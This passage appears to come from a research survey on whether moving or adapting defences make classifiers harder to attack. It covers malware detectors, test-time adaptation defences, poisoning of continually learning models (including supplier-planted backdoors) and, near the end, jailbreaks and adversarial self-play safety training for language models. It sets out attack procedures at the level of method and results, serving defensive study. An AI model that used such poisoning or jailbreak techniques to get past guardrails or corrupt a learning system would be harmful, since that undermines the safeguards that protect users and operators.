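The networks in a random mixture stay the same, so an attacker can prepare for all of them in advance. A system that retrains or adjusts its networks during use is meant to make that preparation useless. When researchers tested such systems with attacks that accounted for the changes, most were about as robust as the same networks would have been without changing, and some were less robust. The main exception retrained a network from scratch and kept the new weights secret.

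### Moving defences in malware detection

The widest comparison of moving target defences is *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, which Rashid and Such released as a preprint in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. It tests classifiers that label software as harmless or malicious based on a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the software asks for a certain permission or calls a certain system function. The attacker adds or removes features until the classifier labels a malicious file harmless, but cannot change any feature the malware needs to run.

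*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) describes a system that switches strategically among models of different kinds, chosen so that attacks transfer poorly between them. The study compared it with three other moving defences, DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep, and with three fixed systems: a single adversarially trained network, a majority vote, and a *veto vote*, which flags a file if any one model does. Both votes used the same models as StratDef.

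One attacker could only send files and read the labels. The other also had the training data. Neither had any weights or knew that the target was moving, though Rashid and Such designed their main transfer attack in case it was:

1. Collect the defence's labels for up to about 1,500 files, or use the training data.
2. Train four substitutes of different kinds: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network.
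3. Alter a malicious file to fool one substitute, then undo any change that would break the malware.
4. Send the file only if it fools at least three of the four.

The query attack copies features from harmless files into the malicious one until the label changes, and it needs no substitutes. An attacker who has the training data starts with the features most common in harmless files, while an attacker without the data picks features at random.

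These are the average success rates, with the highest in brackets:

| Attack | DREBIN (Android) | AndroZoo (Android) | SLEIPNIR (Windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, labels only | 56% (96.3%) | 50.3% (96.1%) | 12.9% (42.3%) |
| Queries, random features | 72% (99%) | 90.3% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| Queries, common features first | 84.6% (99%) | 79.6% (100%) | 91% (94%) |

The transfer rates cover only files that had already fooled the attacker's substitutes, so they aren't the share of all malicious files that got through. Transfer worked poorly on the Windows files partly because the attacker could only add features to them. The query attack got past most defences in fewer than 100 queries on the Android files and fewer than 150 on the Windows files.

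The averages hide large differences between the defences:

| Defence | Did it change during the tests? | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Hardly | Poorly against every kind of attack |
| MTDeep | No, it settled on one model | Poorly against every kind of attack |
| Morphence | Yes, after a set number of queries | About 1% of transfer attacks succeeded on SLEIPNIR, but many query attacks did |
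| StratDef | Yes, from query to query | Under 1% of transfer attacks succeeded on AndroZoo, and about 20% of random query attacks on DREBIN |
| Veto vote | No | No transfer attacks succeeded on SLEIPNIR, and about 20% of random query attacks on DREBIN, but it raised many false alarms |
| Majority vote | No | Little protection against random query attacks |
| One adversarially trained network | No | As good as most of the moving defences against transfer |

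### Did movement make the difference?

The results for DeepMTD and MTDeep are evidence only about their models, because neither defence really changed. DeepMTD seems to have had little idle time to make new networks. The solution to MTDeep's game was a single best model, so MTDeep always used that one.

StratDef allows a better comparison because the majority and veto votes used the same models it did. It beat the majority vote under random query attacks on DREBIN, but this advantage more likely came from which models it used most than from switching between them. The altered files that got past StratDef on DREBIN did so on all 100 repeated attempts. If switching had been stopping attacks, some of the files would have got through on a lucky draw and failed when repeated. The veto vote, which doesn't switch models, also did about as well as StratDef.

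On the other two datasets, the files that beat StratDef worked again only about 54% of the time. Switching had an effect there, but an attacker who can send the same file two or three times would usually get it through.

Morphence renews its pool of models, but most query attacks finished long before a renewal was due. Rashid and Such estimated how long a pool lasts by sending Morphence the same file 10,000 times. The label changed for two stretches, the shorter about 1,000 queries long, so a pool lasts at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can fit a whole attack into one pool's lifetime. Attacks that collected more than 1,000 labels to train a substitute model did run across a renewal, which made the results more erratic but didn't reliably stop the attack. The study didn't test Morphence with renewal turned off, so its results don't separate the effect of renewal from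 the strength of the models.

Rashid and Such recommend using different kinds of models, renewing them independently of users' queries, designing the defence to stay safe if its settings leak, and monitoring for suspicious series of queries. Their results best support the first recommendation, which concerns the choice of models rather than how the defence changes over time.

*Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection* (2026) distinguishes "naive" defences, which cycle between fixed models, from "full" ones, which refresh their models during use, and describes the full ones as more effective. In Rashid and Such's tests, StratDef, a naive defence by this definition, clearly beat DeepMTD, a full one. DeepMTD hardly refreshed anything, so this isn't a fair test of the distinction, but it does show that a renewal mechanism doesn't guarantee robustness.

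These findings apply only in part to images. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 is a large change, and nothing in the malware tests corresponds closely to a budget of 8/255. Attacks on images often need thousands of queries rather than a hundred, so a renewal is more likely to interrupt them. Malware detectors also have only two labels, so any two fooled models agree on the wrong answer, whereas fooled image classifiers may disagree. The problems with the mechanisms should still apply to images. An image classifier that renews only when idle can also remain unchanged during an attack, and repeated queries can reveal its schedule too.

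### Dent: an update for every batch

If a student is renewed every 1,000 queries, an attacker has plenty of time between updates. *Test-time adaptation* removes this gap by adjusting the system to the inputs it is about to classify. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to adversarial examples with a method called Dent.

Dent starts from a trained network with weights $\theta$. For each batch of inputs, it looks for a small adjustment $\Delta$ that makes the network's predictions more confident:

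$$\Delta(x) = \arg\min_{\Delta}\, H\big(f(x;\theta+\Delta)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $H$ is the *entropy* of the output probabilities. For two classes, it is 0.67 when the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. Dent adjusts only the scale and shift parameters in the network's normalisation layers, though some versions also blur the image slightly. It restores the original weights after each batch.

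Wang and colleagues argue that this lets the defender move last, because the attacker computes a gradient on the network as adjusted for the previous version of the image, and the network has changed again by the time the new version arrives. Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the stronger version of Dent, which adjusts the network separately for each image, raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 59.5% to 82.3% and of another from 43.2% to 71.8%.

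These gains would have put Dent far ahead of every fixed defence, but there was reason to doubt them. Making a network more confident in the label it already favours doesn't correct a wrong label, but it can flatten the loss that an attacker follows, as defensive distillation did.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested Dent again on 1,000 images. They first ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting system, as in the original test. Then they attacked the original network as if Dent weren't there, and sent the results to Dent:

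| Underlying network | Without Dent, under AutoAttack | Dent, AutoAttack run on the adapting system | Dent, AutoAttack run on the fixed network | Dent, lowest score in any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. (2019) | 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Hendrycks et al. (2019) | 51.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Wong et al. (2020) | 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Ding et al. (2020) | 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.1% |

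The attacker did much better by ignoring the updates than by trying to follow them. Dent's adjustments disrupted the search for an adversarial example, but they barely changed which examples worked. The last column includes attacks that kept changing the input until the network was confident in the wrong label, so that a small adjustment wouldn't restore the correct one.

Across the seven networks tested, Dent's effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. The small gains are uncertain because the fixed networks faced AutoAttack, while Dent's lowest scores came from other attacks. Chen and colleagues report that Dent broke completely when the attacker could also choose which images shared a batch.

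### Nine more defences that adapt during use

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine other systems that run an iterative procedure on each input. Seven alter the image before classifying it, hoping to undo the attack. The other two alter the network's internal values. For each, they designed a separate attack that assumed full knowledge of the defence, and compared the result with the same network without it. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, except where stated:

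| What the defence does | Time per image, compared with the plain network | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy when re-tested | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential equation (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Raises the network's loss on all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
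| Lowers an attack detector's score | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores patterns typical of natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one step towards images a second network accepts | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrects values between layers (budget 2/255) | 59× | about 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

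In the first five rows, the plain network was already robust, and none of the defences improved it. The detector-based defence made it 5.5 points worse. Three of the others seem to have made it one to two points worse, but each test used about 1,000 images, so differences that small could be due to chance.

The last four defences all improved networks that began with little or no robustness. The noise-removing defence gained the most, nearly 34 points. But all four still scored well below the roughly 48% that ordinary adversarial training gives a small network. An adversarially trained network also classifies each image in a single pass.

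In several of the original tests, the designers ran AutoAttack on the plain network and sent its output to the defended one. But AutoAttack's standard program returns the original image when it fails to fool a network, so most of the "adversarial examples" from a robust network are unaltered images. This mistake is easy to repeat when testing a student. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test, but its score fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues sent the most damaging version of every image, including those that hadn't fooled the plain network.

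The defence that raises confidence in the current label is the most similar to Dent. It is designed not to change the network's decision, so it can only interfere with attacks that rely on the gradient or the scores. An attack that used only the returned labels, with up to 10,000 queries, left both the defended and the plain network at 66.6% accuracy. Adversarial examples made on the plain network reduced both to 63.7%.

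### Adjusting to each input isn't the same as moving

A defence that returns to its original weights after every image is really a fixed classifier with a more complicated formula:

$$g(x) = f\big(x;\,\theta + \Delta(x)\big)$$

The adjustment depends on the image, but the rule for choosing it never changes. The same image gets the same answer today and next month, apart from any added randomness, and an attacker who knows the rule can attack $g$ offline. The nine results therefore test whether adjustment makes a classifier stronger, but they provide little evidence about a student that keeps learning and ends up with different weights.

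Even the randomness seems to have added little to the defence that restores natural patterns. When Croce and colleagues fixed its random choices, robust accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 56.4%.

### When the model learns from the attacked inputs

Systems that learn from the images they are about to classify are harder to attack in principle. If $U$ is the attacker's batch of altered images and $\Gamma(U)$ is the model that the defence produces from it, the attacker has to solve

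$$\max_{U}\; L\big(\Gamma(U),\, U\big)$$

The batch appears twice because changing the images also changes the model they need to fool. A batch that fools the current model may therefore fail against the updated model.

Chen and colleagues solve this by attacking many possible models at once:

1. Make a batch that fools the original model.
2. Run the defence's own update procedure on that batch, to see what model it produces.
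3. Find a new batch that works against all the models collected so far.
4. Repeat from step 2, and keep the batch that did best against the model it produced.

An early version of step 3 used only the latest model, which wasn't always enough. To compare this with attacking all the collected models together, Chen and colleagues built a defence that trains a new network for each batch, using the labelled training images and the unlabelled attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, the defence kept 66.61% accuracy under AutoAttack transferred from a fixed network and 53.98% under the attack that used only the latest model. Attacking all the collected models reduced its accuracy to 5.53%.

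*Runtime masking and cleansing*, or RMC, is the closest of these defences to a continually learning student, because it carries its changes forward. For each new image, RMC finds the most similar images in a store of adversarial training examples, trains briefly on those, and then classifies the new image. The next update starts from the weights that this one produced. Here are its CIFAR-10 results over 1,000 images:

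| Starting network | Frozen, under AutoAttack | RMC, AutoAttack on the starting network | RMC, lowest score in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| Adversarial training | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |

This does compare a frozen network with the same network after it keeps learning, and the frozen one was 4.7 points more robust. The defender also had some advantages. Chen and colleagues say the attacker couldn't see the weights that RMC stored between images and didn't know RMC's random choices. But the attacker knew the starting network and could simulate the updates, which was apparently enough. On unaltered images, though, RMC raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 83.2% to 90.9%, which is perhaps the best argument for using it.

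Some defences use the batch to decide which inputs to reject. One of these, *URejectron*, has theoretical guarantees for simple models. Chen and colleagues tested it on road signs, and it worked as intended against projected gradient descent. But very small changes made with one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks got past it and caused many errors. It also rejected ordinary photographs that were only slightly brighter than usual.

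### Fresh weights that nobody has seen

The same paper has the most encouraging result for renewal. When a batch of images arrives, the defender adversarially trains a new network from scratch, making random choices only after the attacker has fixed the batch. The attacker knows the training procedure, uses it to train ten networks, and looks for changes to the images that fool all ten. Chen and colleagues then test the changed images on the new network.

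On CIFAR-10, the lowest robust accuracy in the tests was 54.12%, compared with 45.29% for a fixed network whose weights the attacker had. On MNIST, the figures were 94.27% and 86.61%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same.

The gain of nearly nine points on CIFAR-10 comes from a real difference in what the attacker can see, so this experiment tests something renewal provides. In Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests, withholding the weights gained the defence about 14 points against an attacker with one substitute network. An attacker with ten substitutes seems to recover some of that, though the two experiments used different networks.

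It is less clear that the change itself matters. A network trained once would presumably score about the same against this attacker as long as its weights stayed secret. Retraining helps by restoring secrecy after a leak, so a system whose weights have not leaked may gain nothing from it.

Training from scratch for every batch is also far too expensive for most operators. A student that gets a few updates each day starts from weights the attacker may already have, so its advantage over a frozen network is probably smaller than nine points.

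### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies makes the full comparison needed to judge a constantly adapting student. It would involve three systems:

- the student, frozen at some point;
- the same student, still updating;
- one fixed model that gets all the computation the updating student uses, for training and for answering queries.

Each system would have to be tested against an attacker who has the current weights, one who has old weights, and one who can only send queries. The attacks would have to be tailored to each system, because an attack that works on a frozen network may fail on an updating one simply because it follows the wrong gradient.

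Croce and colleagues' tests and the re-tests of Dent and RMC come closest to this comparison for an attacker who has the current weights. They showed little or no advantage from a changing defence when the starting network was already robust.

The real test of whether updating protects the student is an attack that uses an old copy of its weights. The experimenter can keep the attack the same and change only the age of the stolen copy, for instance to one, five and twenty updates. If adversarial examples made on older copies work just as well as those made on newer ones, the updating isn't protecting the student.

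A query-only attack has to be able to run across several renewals, keep its partly altered images, and retry failures. The malware tests are of limited use here because most of their attacks were very short.

The hardest test for an updating student may be to outperform a fixed network trained with the same amount of computation. An operator who trains a new student from scratch every week trains 52 in a year, and could instead have used that computation to train one much larger network or to train on more data. The best network on RobustBench scores about 20 points higher with public weights than Chen and colleagues' freshly retrained network did with secret ones. The two systems didn't use the same amount of computation, but a changing student has to beat fixed networks of this kind.

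*HybridMTD*, which combines movement with an ensemble of networks and leaves out adversarial training, would need a further control: the same ensemble, frozen.

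## Can an attacker exploit the student's continued learning?

An attacker who chooses what the student learns from can change the student itself, which is called *data poisoning*. The change stays in the weights and can cause wrong answers to other people's unaltered inputs, whereas an adversarial example affects only one answer.

The risk depends on where the student's training data come from. DeepMTD and Morphence retrain on the original training set, so nothing a user sends affects the next version. But as Ding and colleagues argued, retraining on the same data tends to reproduce the same weaknesses, so these students may change a lot without becoming harder to attack. A student that learns from incoming inputs, as Continual Adversarial Defense does, can learn things that aren't in the trusted data, but attackers supply some of those inputs.

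### Steering a student through its labels

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out how far an attacker can push a student of this kind. A teacher supplies the correct label $y^t$ for each input in a stream. Before the student trains on it, the attacker moves the label towards a target $y^*$:

$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y^t + a\,y^*$$

With $a = 0$ the label stays as it was, and with $a = 1$ the target replaces it. The attacker wants the student's output $s(x)$ to match the target, but also wants to alter the labels as little as possible. The cost of each step is therefore

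$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x)-y^*)^2\big] + \tfrac12\,C\,\mathcal{E}\,a^2$$

where $C$ is the price of altering labels and $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared gap between correct and target labels. The attacker minimises the total cost over all future steps, with later steps counting for less. This is a control problem, because every alteration changes the student that the attacker has to deal with next.

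The simplest case is a linear student that learns from very large batches. If the labels lie a fraction $a$ of the way to the target, the student eventually settles the same fraction of the way there. Call that fraction $d$. Dividing the cost by $\mathcal{E}$ leaves $\tfrac12(1-d)^2 + \tfrac12 C d^2$, which is lowest at

$$d = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

Now suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the attacker wants to reverse every answer. The student's output is then $1-2d$ times the correct one:

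| Price of altering labels, $C$ | Distance moved, $d$ | Output when the correct value is +1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | +0.50 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | +0.05 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0% |

Accuracy collapses suddenly when $C$ falls below 1. An operator who monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong until the student had moved almost halfway to the attacker's target.

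Small batches make the student easier to steer. For an attacker who plans only one step ahead and applies the same $a$ to a whole batch of $P$ examples, Margiotta and colleagues find an average distance of

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

At $C = 1$ this gives $d = 0.75$ for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. With one example at a time, the attacker can make the biggest alterations to the examples that move the student most. In a batch, the differences between examples average out. Larger batches don't help the defender if the attacker can alter each label separately, because $d$ is then 0.75 at any batch size.

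Clean data protects the student more. If the attacker controls only a share $\rho$ of each large batch, the distance falls to $1/(C/\rho + 1)$, which is 9% when $C = 1$ and the attacker controls a tenth of the labels. This formula assumes the attacker can push labels past the target, which isn't possible with ordinary class labels. With those, $d$ can't exceed $\rho$, so the attacker would need more than half of the labels to reverse this student's answers.

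In simulations with linear students, an attacker who planned one step ahead did nearly as well as one who knew the whole future data stream. Margiotta and colleagues then tested the attack on real images, using models from logistic regression to a ResNet-18 that learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s or cats from dogs. In every case, accuracy collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength, and students trained on small batches were again more vulnerable. The attacker could see the student's current weights, and the student had no defence.

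Outsiders usually can't edit a distilled student's labels, because the teacher produces them, but they can choose inputs. When an image fools the teacher, the student trains on it with the wrong label, so an attacker who has the fixed teacher's weights can probably poison a share of the student's training data. Margiotta and colleagues didn't test this attack.

### When the model supplies its own lessons

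Test-time adaptation has no correct labels to learn from, so the model trains on a task whose labels can be generated from the input itself. *Test-time training*, for example, also trains a network to predict whether an image is upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The system rotates each incoming image to all four orientations, takes one training step on the rotation task and then classifies the image. Because the two tasks share most of the network's layers, learning to predict rotation can also improve classification, and the method helps when it does.

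In *Lethean Attack*, Perry (2020) easily broke that link by sending images that were already sideways. The system assumes that images are upright, so every rotation label it trains on is wrong. Perry fed rotated CIFAR-10 training images to a ResNet-18 that began with 90.2% accuracy. A few dozen images seriously reduced its accuracy, and after about 1,000 it had fallen to 10%, the level of chance. Noisy photographs and ordinary adversarial examples reduced accuracy less and more slowly, and images of random pixels had no effect. The attacker needed some suitable photographs but did not need access to the network's weights. However, the network received only poisoned images in the test, which would rarely happen in a busy service.

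Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked other people's inputs through *batch normalisation*. Many networks use this to rescale their internal values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and many adaptive systems recompute both from the current batch. Suppose one unit's values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across 190 ordinary images, but equal 10 for each of an attacker's ten images. The whole batch then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.4, so an ordinary image's value of 1 becomes about 0.2.

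Wu and colleagues chose the malicious images by projected gradient descent, mostly with no limit on how strange they looked. They tested the attack on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, versions of the standard image collections with added noise, blur or weather effects. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 gave one chosen victim image the attacker's label at least 92.8% of the time, against all six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images succeeded at least 82.9% of the time. In another version of the attack, which targeted the whole batch, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the untouched ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0% when the system recomputed only the normalisation.

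This attacker knew the weights before each update and could see everyone else's images, which in practice suggests an insider. Most of the attacks also ignored the weight updates and worked only through the batch's mean and standard deviation, so their effect need not outlast the batch. A student that learns between queries but keeps its normalisation fixed would avoid these attacks. Wu and colleagues partly fixed the normalisation by giving the values stored in training a weight of 60%. Combined with an adversarially trained network, this cut the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on the corrupted photographs. Attacks using more malicious images could still succeed.

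### Repeating the model's own mistakes

*Continual* test-time adaptation keeps each update, so damage can build up. Like Zhang, Gao and colleagues' training method, several of these systems use two copies of the network: a student that learns quickly and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, attacked systems that keep learning from their own predictions. The attacker doesn't alter any images, but picks one class from a labelled set and keeps resubmitting the images in it that the system misclassifies. The system trains on its wrong answers and becomes more confident in them. If it also trains on randomly altered copies of each image, the errors spread to similar images, and in time the system may stop predicting that class.

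The attacker needs no weights, only the returned labels. These are the error rates on corrupted images, averaged over 500 rounds of 64 images and ten choices of victim class:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | Under attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.92% | 72.92% | 39.37% | 39.37% |
| CoTTA | 31.05% | 34.17% | 42.62% | 43.83% |
| EATA | 29.52% | 34.88% | 29.26% | 42.51% |
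| RMT | 28.71% | 35.02% | 33.71% | 41.55% |
| ROID | 28.36% | 37.19% | 28.85% | 47.29% |
| PeTTA | 33.85% | 47.04% | 36.34% | 46.17% |
| TRIBE | 45.37% | 55.02% | 36.08% | 56.91% |
| RoTTA | 44.92% | 58.72% | 37.51% | 53.54% |

Under attack, adaptation still did better than the frozen network on CIFAR-10-C, because the frozen network performed so poorly there. On CIFAR-100-C, all seven methods performed worse than the frozen network.

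CoTTA lost the least, which Hoang and colleagues attribute to its use of the slow-moving teacher, rather than the student, to label the training images. They mostly blame the randomly altered copies and say that the attack can succeed only when a system trains on them. Their own results don't quite fit this claim, because EATA's error rate on CIFAR-100-C rose by 13 points even though, by their account, it doesn't train on altered copies.

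The attack is simple but conspicuous, since the attacker has to keep submitting images for a long time.

### Attackers who can see less

These tests gave the attacker either private information or most of the stream. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) removed both advantages in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*. Their attacker knows the original weights, perhaps from a public download, but not the current ones. The attacker also cannot see other people's images, which share the stream with its own inputs.

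The attacker retrains a substitute on the system's answers after each submission, much as in Model Mimic Attack, to keep up with the changing model. The attacker then uses the substitute to build the next poisoned images, keeping their internal features close to those of ordinary photographs so that the damage carries over to other users.

On CIFAR-10-C, this raised the error rate of TENT, a simple method that trains the model to be more confident, from 19.7% to 73.9%. The same network without adaptation had an error rate of 43.8%. CoTTA's error rate rose only from 16.5% to 18.3% under the worst attack spread evenly through the stream. On ImageNet-C, a burst of poisoned images raised CoTTA's error rate more, from 62.5% to 72.4%.

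Su and colleagues also compared attackers with old and current information, which says something about the value of a moving target. The table gives average CIFAR-10-C error rates for three adaptation methods, using the most damaging attack in each case:

| What the attacker built the images on | Error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 18.9% |
| The original weights | 35.4% |
| A substitute updated from the system's answers | 42.7% |
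| The current weights | 45.5% |

The attacker did ten points worse with only the original weights, so the model's adaptation did hinder the attack. Training a substitute model recovered nearly three-quarters of that loss. These models change only slightly as they adapt, and a student that changed more might be harder to track. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that many users adapt together, where the attack does more damage with full access but still works through a substitute.

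The newest attack is also the hardest to notice because it makes the system misclassify only images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*). The mark could be a sticker on an object that someone else photographs. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or other users' images. They may change each image they submit by up to 16/255.

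On ImageNet-C, between 88% and 97% of the marked images received the attacker's label when they were in the same batch as the attacker's images. The overall mix of predicted labels hardly changed, so an operator watching for a sudden excess of one label would probably miss the attack.

### What each safeguard costs in movement

The student's weights are supposed to move away from their old values as it updates, but most safeguards against poisoning limit how far or how fast they can move.

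A fixed network can serve as an *anchor*. ROID, for instance, blends the original weights back in after each update. If the blend is 1% original and each update moves the student by at most one unit, the student can't get more than 99 units from where it started. This limits the damage from poisoning, but it also keeps the student near any stolen copy of the original. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, anchoring to the original model reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

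The anchor must also be sound, because flaws in an original model can survive adaptation, as Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) show in *AdaptGuard*. On photographs of office objects, one method reached 88.8% accuracy after adapting, but adding a single pattern made on the original model to every image cut this to 69.2%. When the model's supplier had planted a *backdoor* in training, which is a hidden response to a particular mark, accuracy fell to 16.8%. Sheng and colleagues therefore distil a new student on altered and unaltered images instead of copying the suspect weights. This raised accuracy under the two attacks to 85.1% and 61.5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points.

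Slow weight averaging reduces the effect of any one bad batch. Hoang and colleagues found that slower averaging reduced the damage, but only a model that didn't learn at all was immune. Averaging also cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%. Blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images brought it back to about 41%, though they hadn't designed the attack to defeat averaging. Slow averaging also means that the average follows the student very slowly. If the student jumps to new weights and stays there, an average that keeps 99.9% of its old value at each update covers less than a tenth of the distance in 100 updates.

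Filtering removes suspicious inputs before the student learns from them. A common rule is to skip images on which the model is uncertain. In Su and colleagues' tests, this rule cut the error rate from 73.9% to 35.9% when the model was uncertain about the poisoned images, but only from 54.1% to 46.2% when the attacker had designed them to produce confident predictions. Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious images produced more confident predictions than ordinary ones, so the filter let them through. Skipping uncertain images also discards many that the student could learn something new from.

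Training on randomly altered copies can reduce the damage from one attack and increase it from another. In Su and colleagues' tests, adding this training to the filter lowered the two error rates to 20.1% and 24.0%, probably because random changes disrupt carefully chosen pixels. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, stronger alterations made the damage worse, because the attacker's images were ordinary photographs and the copies only spread the mistake.

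Perry suggests rejecting updates that push the weights against the direction of earlier ones. He didn't test the idea and admits that it would hinder adaptation to sudden but genuine changes.

None of these studies tests the obvious precaution of checking each new version of the student on trusted, held-out images before deploying it. Such a check should catch Perry's attack early, because a few dozen images already do visible damage. It would work less well against slow poisoning. One more error per 1,000 images is no reason to reject an update, but 100 such updates lower accuracy by ten percentage points, so the operator should compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. Measuring the loss as well as the accuracy would also help, because accuracy in Margiotta and colleagues' model stays perfect until just before the collapse. A check on ordinary images can't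 find a weakness that appears only when an image carries the attacker's mark. If the held-out images are out of date, the check may also reject necessary changes.

*Rollback* means returning a model to an earlier version when something goes wrong. Hoang and colleagues consider a full reset to the original weights the only remedy once a model has collapsed. A milder form resets a random 1% of the weights at each update. In Su and colleagues' tests, this lowered the error rate from 73.9% to 50.7% when used alone, but gave no further improvement when added to the combination of filtering, altered copies and averaging.

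Resetting the student can undermine a moving target defence because it restores weights that an attacker may already have, and every adversarial example made for them works again. An attacker with a copy of those weights could poison the student to force a reset. Training a new student from scratch on trusted data avoids this, but takes much longer than restoring a saved file.

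## Has continual retraining made language models harder to attack?

With a language model, the attacker changes the words of a request instead of the pixels of an image. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. To adapt the defence, developers update either the model's refusal training or a *guardrail*, a separate and usually much smaller classifier that blocks harmful prompts or answers.

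The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. Language models have no equivalent of a perturbation budget, because an attacker can reword a request in any way that keeps its meaning. A success rate therefore describes only the prompts tested.

The comparison with a student network fails in other ways too. A harmful answer has to get past both the guardrail and the model behind it, so the two don't vote. Most guardrails learn from labelled prompts rather than from a fixed teacher. Each update usually trains the guardrail on an attack that the last version missed, whereas DeepMTD and Morphence retrain on the same data just to make their models different. Guardrail updates are closer to the kind of change Goodfellow argued for, because they respond to attacks that worked. But any benefit may come from the new data rather than from making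 the attacker's knowledge out of date.

### Training attacker and defender together

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model to play both sides:

1. Pick a request from a list, half of it harmful and half harmless but similar in form.
2. In the attacker's role, the model rewrites the request without changing what it asks for.
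3. In the defender's role, the same model answers.
4. A separate classifier judges whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it was a refusal.
5. The defender earns a reward for a harmless answer and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker earns the opposite, and both results update the shared weights.

They also offer a theoretical guarantee. Let $r(a,d)$ be the score for answer $d$ to prompt $a$, negative if the answer is harmful and zero for a plain refusal. The two sides play

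$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\;\max_{\text{defender}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[r(a,d)]$$

The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt still got a harmful answer, the attacker would send only that prompt and push the score below zero. So no such prompt exists at equilibrium. But "harmful" means whatever the judge scores as harmful, and a model that refuses everything also never gives a harmful answer. Real training also stops well short of equilibrium.

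These are the attack success rates for a model with 14 billion weights on four collections of attack prompts:

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
| Further training on fixed attacks | 12.2% | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

On three of the four collections, training against an attacker that keeps learning worked better than training against a fixed list of attacks. On a similar model, the two methods took about the same time to train, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the difference.

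Those prompts were written before the training, so Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test on the finished models, using three automated attack programs that adjust to the model they are attacking. The most successful program still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-weight model, down from 76% before training, and 80% of the time against a smaller version, down from 88%. The other two succeeded 10.8% and 10.5% of the time against the larger model, down from 21.8% and 17.0%. These results compare the trained models only with the originals, so they don't show whether self-play protects against new attackers better than training on fixed attacks does.

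### Two models instead of one

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using a single model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. It rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, because an attacker rewarded for any bad response could succeed by making the defender produce nonsense. Slowly averaged copies of both models generate the training conversations, much like the averaged teacher that Zhang, Gao and colleagues used for images.

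Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also use two models but update them in turn, ten steps at a time. They use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same task against one another. They train the attacker alone first, because an untrained attacker loses so easily that the defender learns little from it. All the defenders below started from the same model with 7 billion weights:

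| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
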